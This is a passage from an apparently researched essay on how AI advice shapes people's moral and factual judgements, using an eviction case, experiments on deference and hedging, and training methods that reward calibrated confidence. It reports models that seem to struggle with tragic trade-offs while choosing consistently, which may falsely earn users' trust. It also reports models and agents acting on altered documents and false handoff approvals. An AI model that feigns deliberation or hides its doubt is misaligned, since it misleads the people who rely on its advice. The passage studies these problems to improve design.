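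Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that people make the decision points in their work visible and state their assumptions, and that agents present the best case for each option or ask for the user's view first. For organisations, they conclude that a signature on a recommendation, normally evidence of independent judgement, is weaker evidence if the signatory usually follows an agent. A landlord would need to decide which choices require an officer's own judgement and allow time for them. Otherwise, a thousand signed notices might agree about the hardship clause only because the officers used the same system.

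### Fewer people say "I don't know"

The analysts had to recommend something, but a housing officer can hold a case open until she knows more. Access to an AI system may make people less willing to do that. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (July 2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro report five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant got six difficult questions about films, such as what colour the team's uniform is in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could leave any of them unanswered.

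In the first experiment, people without AI withheld 36% of their answers, while those who could consult a language model withheld 6%. The model had sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with answers it had generated earlier, all of them wrong. This time, people withheld 44% of answers without AI and 3% with it. In a later experiment, the advice appeared without people asking for it, and the share of withheld answers fell from 35% to 1%.

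The AI users were more confident and less accurate. In the experiment that measured confidence from 0 to 100, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. Across the experiments that recorded accuracy, when no money was at stake, people answered 27.5% of questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. So some AI users must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

The researchers then paid some participants ten cents for each correct answer, took away ten cents for each wrong one, and gave nothing for a withheld answer, so answering would earn money on average only if the chance of being right was above one half. The payment made people consult the AI less and improved the accuracy of those who had access to it, but it did little to bring back "I don't know" answers. When every question came with a reminder of the payment, people withheld 41% of answers without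 AI and 8% with it.

Without AI, participants answered 27% of the questions correctly and about 32% incorrectly, losing an average of half a cent per question. With AI, they answered 16% correctly and 76% incorrectly, losing 6 cents per question. The people who had AI may still have thought they were betting sensibly. In the earlier paid experiment, average confidence was 73.5 for people with AI, well above 50, and 37.7 for people without it. This suggests that the main problem was misplaced confidence rather than a willingness to guess.

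Marcoccia and colleagues chose obscure visual details because the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. They argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers therefore cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The tool was indeed unreliable, but participants couldn't have known beforehand how unreliable, and many will have had better experiences with other AI systems. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered all but the hardest question correctly. Nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers as much, although people would have more reason to rely on it.

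Film trivia also differs from eviction because anyone can look up the colour of a uniform, and no one loses a home if the answer is wrong. The closest parallel in the housing file is a missing fact, such as why the rent stopped. Without a recommendation, the officer might notice that she doesn't know and phone the benefits office. If the experiments' results carry over, seeing "proceed" could make her feel that she already knows enough. We can infer less from them about an officer who has every fact and is still torn.

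### Experiments with moral advice

There are fewer experiments on moral advice, and most are simpler. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports the experiment mentioned earlier. ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against it. Each of 767 American participants read one of these arguments and then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a stranger off a bridge.

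Participants were more likely to accept the sacrifice after reading an argument for it than after reading one against it, even when they knew that a chatbot had written the argument. As in the Anthropic trial, the advice varied, so the researchers could measure its influence without deciding which advice was right. Four-fifths of the participants said that they would have made the same judgement without the advice. But the judgements that participants said they would have made on their own also tended to match the argument they had read.

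This is now an old result about an early chatbot, and participants read only a short statement about a famous puzzle that many people find artificial. It shows that moral advice from AI can influence people, but it is a poor guide to how much a current system, which can discuss the details of a case for an hour, would influence a professional who has to sign the notice.

Following an adviser's verdict is also different from accepting its reasons. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) separates the two by building three AI advisers from each participant's own values. Across eight everyday dilemmas, one adviser matches both the decision those values favour and the reasons behind it, another matches only the decision, and the last matches only the reasons. Participants choose which adviser they would rather ask, and which, if any, they would consult, let draft a message or let act for them on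 new tasks. In the housing office, two officers might both accept "proceed", one because she agrees that fairness to other tenants comes first and the other because she thinks the brother could easily move elsewhere. Both would look the same in a record of how often officers follow the system, but only the second would need to change her mind if the brother had nowhere to go.

### Evidence that people resist

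Other studies suggest that people are wary of moral judgements from machines. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, asked 230 people to read moral judgements written by humans and by language models, guess which were which, and say whether they agreed. Participants preferred the models' judgements overall, but agreed less with those they believed came from AI. They may have disagreed with a judgement because they thought a machine wrote it, or guessed that a machine wrote it because they disagreed with it.

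Myers and Everett (2025) found a similar wariness in four studies with 2,604 participants, reported in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*. Participants trusted AI advisers on moral questions less than human ones. Even those who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with it more in future than with a human adviser.

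The best evidence of resistance comes from people doing their actual jobs. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of possible child maltreatment to investigate, and a computer program gives each report a risk score. A technical fault made the program show some wrong scores, which *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used as a natural experiment. The workers' decisions changed after the program arrived, so they were not ignoring it, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

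One difference between these workers and the analysts who followed a coin flip 86% of the time is that the workers could find evidence against a bad score. They had the details of the call and other records, and a low score could look odd beside an alarming report. The analysts had data too, but the agent's choice wasn't wrong, so the data couldn't reveal an error. People may therefore be fairly good at rejecting advice that conflicts with the facts and still accept whichever defensible option an adviser puts forward. If so, there is much less reason to worry about advice on the rent account than about advice on the hardship clause.

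The settings differ in other ways, so this explanation is only a hypothesis. The call workers made such decisions every day and saw only a score, while the analysts worked on an unfamiliar subject with an agent that could argue. A call worker could also hesitate because a child might come to harm. An experiment that randomised advice on contested cases among experienced caseworkers would distinguish these explanations better than either study can.

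### What people say and what they do

Much of the evidence of resistance concerns attitudes, and people often misreport how much they rely on advice. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the listed prices of houses and asked estate agents and students to value them. The listed prices influenced the estate agents, who had seven to nine years' experience on average, as strongly as they influenced the students. The students admitted this, while the estate agents mostly denied it and attributed their valuations to the features of the house, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

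The Anthropic trial found a similar gap between how much AI influenced people and how much influence they acknowledged. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI doesn't fully measure its influence. A landlord who relies on a questionnaire to judge the system's influence on officers could therefore be misled. An officer could truthfully say that she distrusts AI on moral questions and present her reasons for ending the tenancy as her own, even though she took them from the system's first paragraph.

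People who distrust AI moral advisers may also forget that distrust when they use AI at work. Survey respondents have no files waiting and can think about machines in general, while an officer at work sees a particular recommendation that may not be labelled as moral advice. "Policy permits ending a tenancy after three months of arrears" looks like information, so the officer has no obvious reason to apply their doubts about AI moral advisers to it. The survey results could therefore be accurate and still predict little about how officers use summaries.

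### When the reader is another AI system

AI systems also defer to documents and to other programs. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six language models on questions accompanied by documents that contained altered facts. The models replaced their own correct answer with the document's wrong one more than 60% of the time, although they did so less often when the altered fact was wildly implausible. Those models are now old, but in Chu's more recent tests, agents similarly acted on false approvals in handoff summaries. An AI reader can also misjudge whether a person has committed to an answer. Marcoccia and colleagues had planned to use GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to check how they had sorted responses, but both models were unreliable at telling withheld answers from attempted ones. If the housing officer replied "probably proceed, but I'd want to know about the brother first", a program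 with the same weakness might record her reply as a decision and post the notice.

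## What changes when the ambiguity is shown

An officer who sees only "proceed" has no reasons against it in front of her. Showing her what makes the case hard could fix that, but it might only give her more to read. Researchers have mostly studied this with questions that have known answers, such as medical facts, and measured whether people catch more of an AI system's mistakes when its output expresses doubt. They have run fewer experiments on moral advice, and none seems to compare the decisions people make after one-sided moral advice with those they make after seeing both sides.

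### Confidence figures and hedging words

A confidence figure, such as "72% confident", is a short way to show doubt and should help the reader decide which answers to check. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI helped them by identifying this ingredient, and it was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw "The AI is X% confident in its suggestion" whenever the system was unsure. They did no better than people who saw only the suggestion and an explanation. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which a confidence figure did improve performance, so it may help with some tasks.

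On a moral question, a confidence figure could at most estimate how many officers would agree. Nobody seems to have tested how such an estimate affects moral decisions.

Chatbots usually express doubt in words, if at all, and much of it never reaches the reader. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans to read models' answers to factual questions and estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are now old. Their internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78, where guessing would give 0.5. The participants, who saw only the text, scored 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

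Participants were less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system whose wording matches its internal confidence by keeping only the responses where the two already matched. People's estimates became more accurate, but were still not as accurate as the models' own.

Better wording can convey only the uncertainty a model registers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews several methods for distinguishing a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones, and reports AUCs of about 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. It also explains that good calibration is not enough, since a model that is right three-quarters of the time and always reports 75% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use that figure to decide which answers to check. The paper estimates that cutting a model's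 error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would mean discarding more than half of its correct ones.

Kim and colleagues tested hedging words in an experiment where 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the internet. Most also saw answers from an AI system that was right only half the time. Some of these people saw a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", at the start of half of the answers. Others saw an impersonal hedge there instead, such as "It's not clear, but".

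People who saw the AI's answers without hedges got 63.9% of the questions right. First-person hedges raised this to 72.8%, while impersonal hedges raised it to 67.9%, which was not a significant gain. People without any AI did best, at 74.2%. First-person hedges therefore undid most of the damage caused by a bad system, but this doesn't show that a good system should hedge more.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges contained no information about which answers were wrong. They seem to have worked by making people check. In the first-person group, people reported using the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. A first-person hedge raised accuracy from 44% to 52% on questions the AI got wrong, but lowered accuracy from 92% to 89% on questions the AI got right. By these rough figures, random hedging would do more harm than good once a system was right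 about three-quarters of the time. Hedges may also have less effect elsewhere. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that people relied heavily on a model's answers whether or not the wording expressed certainty.

The choice between "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear" matters more for moral ambiguity than for medical facts. People who saw first-person hedges were more likely to blame the uncertainty on the AI's limits (21%, compared with 7% for impersonal hedges). Those who saw impersonal hedges more often thought the question was hard or the evidence conflicting. That is the right conclusion about the hardship clause, which is unclear however good the system is. An officer who reads "I'm not sure whether the clause applies" might wait for a better system when she should ask the head of housing. But the impersonal wording had the weaker effect on accuracy,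 so it may be easier to ignore.

### Arguments for both sides

The officer can learn from a hedge that there is some doubt, but she needs to know what the doubt is about before she can act on it. In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which gives people evidence for and against each possible answer and makes no recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual approach of "recommend and defend", which may push people to accept a recommendation without question or reject it outright. Evaluative AI is meant to support people's natural habit of comparing hypotheses when they reason.

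In this form, the housing summary might read:

> The tenant is five months in arrears and has no repayment plan. The file does not explain why the rent stopped. The case for ending the tenancy is that policy permits it after three months and other tenants have lost homes over smaller debts. The case for waiting is that the tenant cares for a disabled brother, who lives in the flat. It is unclear whether "exceptional hardship" covers the brother. The tenant disputes a neighbour's noise complaint.

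This version has 64 words, compared with 34 in the original, and would take the officer perhaps ten seconds longer to read. But if a system missed the brother, its list would omit him and look just as tidy. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes building such systems on computational argumentation, a branch of AI that records which arguments support or attack which others. Such a record could keep the hardship exception attached to the permission it limits. The work is a position paper and includes no test on users.

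*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) tested the approach on 290 people with a word puzzle. Participants saw 16 words, some of them misleading, and judged whether a particular theme was present. One group had no AI. Three groups saw an AI's recommendation, one on its own, one with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and one with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but saw no recommendation. The AI was right 70% of the time.

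Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People using evaluative AI, who explored the evidence without a recommendation, took 48.5 seconds per decision, while those who saw only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds.

The groups did differ in how much evidence they needed before accepting that a theme was present. Benk and Miller measured this with the criterion *c* from signal detection theory:

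c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A hit is accepting a theme that is present, a false alarm is accepting one that is absent, and z converts the rate of each into a position on the normal curve. A lower *c* means accepting a theme on less evidence. Suppose two officers look for illegal subletting. One catches 50% of the tenants who sublet and wrongly accuses 10% of those who don't, which gives a *c* of 0.64. The other catches 60% and wrongly accuses 15%, which gives a *c* of 0.39. They are about equally good at telling the two kinds of tenant apart, but the second officer accuses tenants on weaker evidence.

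A recommendation alone lowered *c* by 0.19 compared with having no AI. The drop was 0.34 when the recommendation came with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and 0.21 when it came with tools for exploring alternatives. Knowing more about the task did not protect people from this effect. Adding doubts or alternatives to a recommendation did not restore people's normal standard of evidence, which counts against outputs such as "Proceed, on balance, but a colleague could reasonably wait".

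The evidence for leaving out the recommendation is less firm. When the AI gave no recommendation, *c* was 0.09 lower than with no AI, but the difference was not significant. The standard error was 0.06, so the true drop could be anywhere from nothing to about 0.2, which is as large as the estimated effect of a recommendation alone. The experiment also used puzzles with right answers, so it cannot show that a "proceed" recommendation makes an officer want less evidence before she ends a tenancy, though that is plausible.

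### Asking the reader to decide first

The officer could still skim both lists and pick a side. Cognitive forcing functions are meant to prevent this by interrupting quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and a requirement to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. For the housing file, the system could ask for the officer's view before it shows any arguments:

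> The tenant is five months in arrears and has no repayment plan. Policy permits ending a tenancy after three months of arrears, except in "exceptional hardship". The tenant cares for a disabled brother, who lives in the flat, and disputes a neighbour's noise complaint. Does the exception cover the brother? Why did the rent stop? The file does not explain. You can see the arguments on each side after you record your answers.

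This version also has 64 words. The question about the rent gives the officer a reason to phone the benefits office. That may matter because access to AI can make people less willing to say they don't know.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing functions in their experiment with meals. Some participants chose an ingredient before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Others waited 30 seconds for the suggestion or had to click a button to see it. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% in the forcing groups and 49% among people without AI. Forcing therefore closed a bit less than half of the gap between seeing the suggestion immediately and having no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than the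 other two.

Across all questions, people answered correctly about as often with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so these figures imply that forcing lowered the share of right answers on the other three-quarters from about 72% to 67%. Forcing apparently led people to reject more of the AI's good suggestions as well as more of its bad ones. It would still be worthwhile where following a bad suggestion does much more harm than ignoring a good one, which may be true of evictions.

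Buçinca and colleagues' task did not involve a moral decision, and there appears to be no comparable test that did, so the results for moral decisions might be better or worse. Officers who record a view first can't simply adopt the system's, but they may then defend their own against a good argument. Having a view doesn't guarantee independence either, since analysts in the Anthropic trial often switched sides when the agent disagreed.

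### Reasons beside a moral verdict

Many systems already give reasons for their recommendations, and researchers have tested whether those reasons matter in moral advice. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) returned to the bridge version of the trolley problem with 1,269 Americans. Participants first read advice from ChatGPT for or against pushing the stranger. The researchers had deleted ChatGPT's argument from half of the versions.

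| ChatGPT's advice | Approved after advice to push | Approved after advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| With an argument | 70% | 27% |
| Without an argument | 77% | 23% |

Adding an argument to the advice made no significant difference. The pattern was similar when the researchers attributed the same advice to an unnamed "moral advisor". People who followed ChatGPT's advice did rate it as more plausible when it came with an argument (4.31 versus 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 6). Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find a dilemma unpleasant, so they welcome any advice that relieves them of it and justify their judgement afterwards. They collected the data in May 2023 and reused ChatGPT answers from their earlier experiment, so this result is dated too.

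*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett) found a similar result with everyday dilemmas. Participants found human advisers more trustworthy, but language models persuaded them just as much. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, although absurd reasons may have made advice less persuasive. People seem to notice when a reason is nonsense, but otherwise its quality seems to influence them little. "Arrears are two months past the policy's limit" is not nonsense, so an officer who reads it beside "proceed" may be no harder to persuade than one who reads "proceed" alone.

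*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* built three AI advisers from each participant's values and found that people care about reasons when they choose whom to ask. Suppose a woman who puts her family above her career has to choose between a promotion and more time with her children. One adviser tells her to take the promotion because the money will help her care for them. The 121 participants picked this kind of adviser, which appealed to their values but recommended against the option those values seemed to favour, in 40% of cases. They picked the adviser that matched both their values and the favoured option in 31%, and the one that matched only the option in 29%. The last two did not differ significantly, so a mismatch in reasons made little difference when the adviser recommended the favoured option.

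*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* takes this as a sign that people may want to hear an alternative if it appeals to something they care about. A housing system could, for example, point out to an officer who cares most about equal treatment that the hardship exception also applies to every tenant. But some participants may simply have liked having a respectable excuse. An adviser who recommends the promotion for the children's sake gives the woman a generous reason to do what benefits her, and the preference for such advisers was stronger in dilemmas that set concern for others against personal success. The researchers also used a questionnaire to infer which option participants favoured, and did not ask them what they would do.

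The preference disappeared when participants chose advisers for new tasks. They refused all three advisers 12% of the time when they only wanted advice, and 38% of the time when the adviser would act for them. These were hypothetical choices, and no adviser presented both sides. The study supports showing reasons beside a verdict, since people use them to choose an adviser, but it doesn't show whether reasons lead to better decisions.

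### Signals that a choice is hard

A system can also simply describe a choice as difficult. *Crocodile Tears*, a December 2025 working paper by Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu from Harvard's Ash Center, questions whether such signals deserve trust. The study tested models, not readers. In April 2025, it ran four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 times each. The models made three kinds of choice and rated the difficulty of each one. A "tragic" trade-off sets two moral values against each other, such as workers' safety and protecting the environment. A "taboo" trade-off sets a moral value against something like profit. A "routine" trade-off involves no moral value, as when a better-paid job has a longer commute.

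The models rated the difficulty of tragic trade-offs at 4.69 on average, compared with 2.30 for taboo ones. But they chose the same option in 87% of the tragic trials, whereas people in earlier research had split about evenly. Hubbard and colleagues compare this to crocodile tears, and warn that models may "falsely earn the trust of their users" by appearing to struggle. In the Ash Center's *Q & A*, Hubbard says the result suggests a "hidden hierarchy of values".

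A habit of choosing whichever option comes first might account for part of the 87%. The favoured option came first in the tragic trade-offs, and in the routine ones, which involved no moral hierarchy, the models chose the first option 26 times and the second only three times. Consistent choices also don't prove that a difficulty rating is false, because a judge can find a case hard and still decide it the same way each time. The ratings were somewhat informative, since they distinguished the tragic trade-offs from the taboo ones, although the models rated choosing between jobs about as hard as the tragic choices.

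The best available evidence on whether such signals win unearned trust is indirect. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, hedges did not make people see the AI as more trustworthy, and first-person hedges made them less keen to use it. But people could react quite differently to "this is a heartbreaking decision", which suggests a conscience, than to "I'm not sure", which admits a weakness. At least one participant in the experiment thought the AI hedged to seem more human and thoughtful. A new experiment could test the effect directly by adding a sentence about how hard the decision is to otherwise identical moral advice and measuring how often people follow the advice.

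Until someone runs that experiment, the safest signals are those the officer can check. She can check the policy if the model writes "Unclear: whether 'exceptional hardship' covers the brother", but she has nothing to look up if it writes "This is a heartbreaking decision. Proceed." Hubbard and colleagues suggest that models either explain their trade-offs and how much weight they give each value, or alert users to the ambiguity and make no recommendation. The second option is easier to trust because a model's account of its weights may not match the weights implied by its choices.

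### What it costs to show more

The extra time is the easiest drawback to measure. Benk and Miller's participants took about 1.7 times as long without a recommendation as with one. If that ratio held for an officer who spends ten minutes on each of 40 files, her work would grow from under seven hours to more than eleven. She might reasonably prefer to spend the extra hours on the few files that need them.

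Showing ambiguity everywhere could also make people stop noticing it. Suppose the system marks 36 of the 40 files as morally contested, but officers would disagree about only eight of them. At least 28 of the flags would waste her time, and by Friday she might be skipping all of them, including the one about the brother. Such warning fatigue is a reasonable fear, but none of the experiments on hedges or two-sided evidence described above measured it. Kim and colleagues' experiment was a single session with eight questions, and they caution that people may behave differently with repeated use. Officers may keep noticing a flag that describes the specific problem for longer than a standard line about "ethical considerations", because it differs from file to file.

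A list of arguments also makes it easier to justify a decision already made. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites research showing that people tend to look for information that confirms what they believe. An officer who wants to clear her files could copy the line "For ending the tenancy" into the notice and ignore the next one. The original summary at least gave her fewer arguments to borrow. The landlord could require her to record the best argument for the option she rejects, as some doctors must consider an alternative diagnosis, but that would take still more time.

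People also tend to dislike the designs that make them think. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants who trusted and liked a design more did worse on the questions the AI got wrong. Forcing functions also tended to help people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. A landlord who chose the system its officers liked most might therefore choose the one that did least to stop them following bad advice. AI developers face a similar problem, because they train models on people's ratings of answers, and Zhou and colleagues found that raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty.

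## Training models to convey ambiguity

If people rate answers lower for admitting doubt, training on those ratings will teach a model to hide doubt, even if its developer wants the opposite. Anthropic and OpenAI have published documents about how their models should behave, so we can compare what the companies want with what common training methods reward.

### What developers ask for in writing

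*Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out the values and behaviour the company intends its model Claude to have. According to a critique in Lawfare, it prescribes professional reticence on contested political and social questions, which means Claude should keep its opinions to itself, as a civil servant does at work. On ethics in general, Anthropic relies on Claude's judgement, and wants it to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent" even where people are morally uncertain or disagree. The Lawfare critic objects that this amounts to telling Claude, "weigh these, good luck".

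Reticence on political questions would not help the housing officer much. A model could decline to discuss whether eviction is ever justified and still answer "proceed", because a rent file doesn't look like a political question. The landlord's system might also fall outside the constitution, which Anthropic wrote for its general-access models and which does not fully fit some of its specialised ones.

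OpenAI updated its equivalent, the Model Spec, in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should be truthful about their uncertainty and strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage that comes close to asking models to show ambiguity. OpenAI warns there against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but it should not treat a prediction of her decision as a decision she has already made. By this standard, a system that expects the officer to end the tenancy should still tell her about the brother.

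The Spec also makes objectivity the default. Users and developers can ask for a particular viewpoint, but a model should not adopt one just because it guesses that they would like it, according to 林's *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The landlord could therefore tell the system to argue for ending tenancies. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), notes that users may not know about a developer's instructions, and that a model running inside another company's software cannot tell whether it has any user besides the developer. Such a model may have no sign that an officer will read its output.

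Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The housing file is difficult because the considerations conflict. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the new version, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may fall short of its constitution. Developers can change how models behave only by changing what they reward in training.

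### How ordinary rewards favour one confident answer

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores come from people's preferences, a small majority can end up determining every answer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer "proceed" and 40% prefer "wait", and each answer's reward is the share of raters who prefer it. A model that recommends "proceed" a fraction x of the time earns on average

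0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x

which is highest when x is 1.

Developers usually limit this effect by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the original model. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, give the standard objective, which is in effect

average reward − τ × KL(trained model, original model)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The model that maximises this multiplies the original odds of "proceed" by e^((0.6 − 0.4)/τ). If the original model recommended "proceed" 60% of the time, its odds were 1.5. With τ at 0.1, the odds rise to about 11, so the trained model recommends "proceed" 92% of the time. Halving τ raises that to 99%.

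For mathematics and coding problems, developers can use a simpler reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 55% chance of being right receives 0.55 on average if it answers and 0 if it writes "I don't know", so guessing always has the higher expected reward. Mentioning its doubt adds nothing to the reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) explains that such training can suppress plausible alternatives, so that a model keeps giving the same dominant answer. This would fit the near-unanimous answers in the medical cases, although the medical study does not show what caused them.

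### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can remove a model's incentive to present guesses as facts by making it state its confidence and scoring that confidence along with its answer. The aim is calibration, which means that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

The score has to be a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. A common example is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If a tenant's true chance of missing a payment is 70%, three forecasts compare as follows.

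| Forecast | Penalty if the tenant misses a payment | Penalty if the tenant pays | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the penalty were the size of the gap rather than its square, it would average 0.42 for the 70% forecast and 0.30 for the 100% forecast, so exaggerating would lower the penalty.

In 2025 Damani and colleagues built the Brier score into training with a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. As Puri and colleagues describe it, the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

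reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The slope of this expression as q changes is 2(p − q), so the expected reward rises with q until q = p, where it is highest, and then falls. A model with a 55% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.10 if it claims certainty and about 0.30 if it reports 55%.

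When q equals p, the expected reward is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Not every proper scoring rule has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average, even if the model stated its confidence honestly. The model would do better to write nonsense with a stated confidence of zero, which would earn 0. Damani and colleagues' proof that RLCR rewards both accuracy and calibration covers only a particular class of scoring rules.

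Puri and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, with and without the calibration term. The version with it gave a correct medical diagnosis 55% of the time, compared with 50% for the version without. It was slightly less accurate on general-knowledge questions with some of the evidence removed (17% compared with 19%) and on programming tasks (27% compared with 29%). Rewarding honest confidence therefore did little to reduce accuracy.

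### Rewarding text for what readers learn from it

RLCR attaches a confidence figure to one short answer, but a summary contains many claims. To handle longer text, Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, scored the reader's forecasts instead of the model's. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets readers make calibrated forecasts about related questions. Earlier work had matched the wording of single claims to their chance of being right.

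The researchers took existing sets of questions and answers and used a language model to turn each question into a request for a paragraph on the topic. Llama 2 7B, the model they were training, wrote many paragraphs for each request. Another language model then merged these into one, stating confidence in each claim based on how often it appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs gave the band Alt-J as the answer and 5% gave Blur, the merged paragraph would describe Alt-J as very likely and Blur as a slim possibility. Training on the merged paragraphs taught Llama to express confidence in this way.

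Reinforcement learning came next. The model wrote a paragraph, and a simulated reader used it to give a probability to each possible answer to the original question. The reward was

reward = ln(probability the reader gave to the correct answer)

This is a logarithmic score, like the one that fails in RLCR. It works here because the question is fixed in advance. A model that writes nonsense gets a low reward because the reader has to guess the answer.

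Suppose the true chance that a tenant will miss another payment is 72%. A summary that leads the officer to forecast 72% scores −0.59 on average. One that leads her to forecast 99% scores −1.30, because the penalty is very large when the tenant pays after all.

Band and colleagues' reward does not depend on the reader's values. With calibrated forecasts, people can work out the expected loss of each action using their own judgement of how bad each outcome would be. An officer with a cut-off of 0.5 and another with a cut-off of 0.8 could read the same summary and reasonably act differently, much as Jeffrey wanted for the doctor and the vet.

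In tests with human and automated readers, the trained model was significantly better calibrated than versions trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to writing biographies, which it was not trained to do. Llama 2 is now an old, small model, so the size of the gain may differ in current systems.

The choice of training questions would matter a great deal for housing files. If every question were about rent, a summary could leave out the brother without lowering the reward. If the landlord added "Who else lives in the flat?" and "Does the policy have any exceptions?", leaving out the brother or the hardship clause would lower it. These questions have right answers, even though "Should this tenancy end?" may not. Such training could therefore teach a model to pass on the facts that make a case morally ambiguous.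 Band and colleagues did not try it on case files, and someone would have to choose the questions.

### When there is no answer key

Neither method can score an answer to the moral question itself. RLCR scores an answer partly by whether it was correct, and a file that reasonable officers would decide differently does not establish that. A developer has to replace c with something else, and what the model learns depends on the replacement.

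Counting the majority's answer as correct would cause the same problem as majority labels did for the classifier. If 60% of officers would end the tenancy, a model trained on the majority verdicts of large panels could answer "proceed" with 98% confidence, and the officer using it would probably conclude that hardly anyone disagreed.

Scoring each answer against one randomly chosen officer works better. The expected reward has the same form as before, but p is now the share of officers who agree with the answer. The model does best to answer "proceed" with 60% confidence. The system would have to tell the officer that this figure is an estimate of how many of her colleagues would give the same answer, because "60% confident" could otherwise sound like the probability that the answer is right.

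### Matching the answers of a named group

The same idea works with more than two answers. It is the basis of training for distributional match, the closeness of a model's spread of answers to the spread in a named group of people. If a share s(a) of the group gives answer a, and the model gives that answer a probability m(a), training minimises the cross-entropy

−Σ s(a) ln m(a)

which is smallest when m(a) equals s(a) for every answer. For a 60–40 split, a model that matches the officers scores 0.67, while one that puts 95% on "proceed" scores 1.23. Developers don't need to calculate the shares, because training a model to predict people's individual answers one at a time has the same effect.

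The fine-tuning on kidney decisions described earlier worked this way. But matching a group's answers does not by itself show the officer that people disagree, so the system also has to report how the answers were split.

### Giving several answers at once

Puri and colleagues trained models to put several answers in one response. One version of their reward counts how many of the K answers are on a list of valid ones. Another, a successor to RLCR, also asks for a confidence in each answer and subtracts the average Brier penalty:

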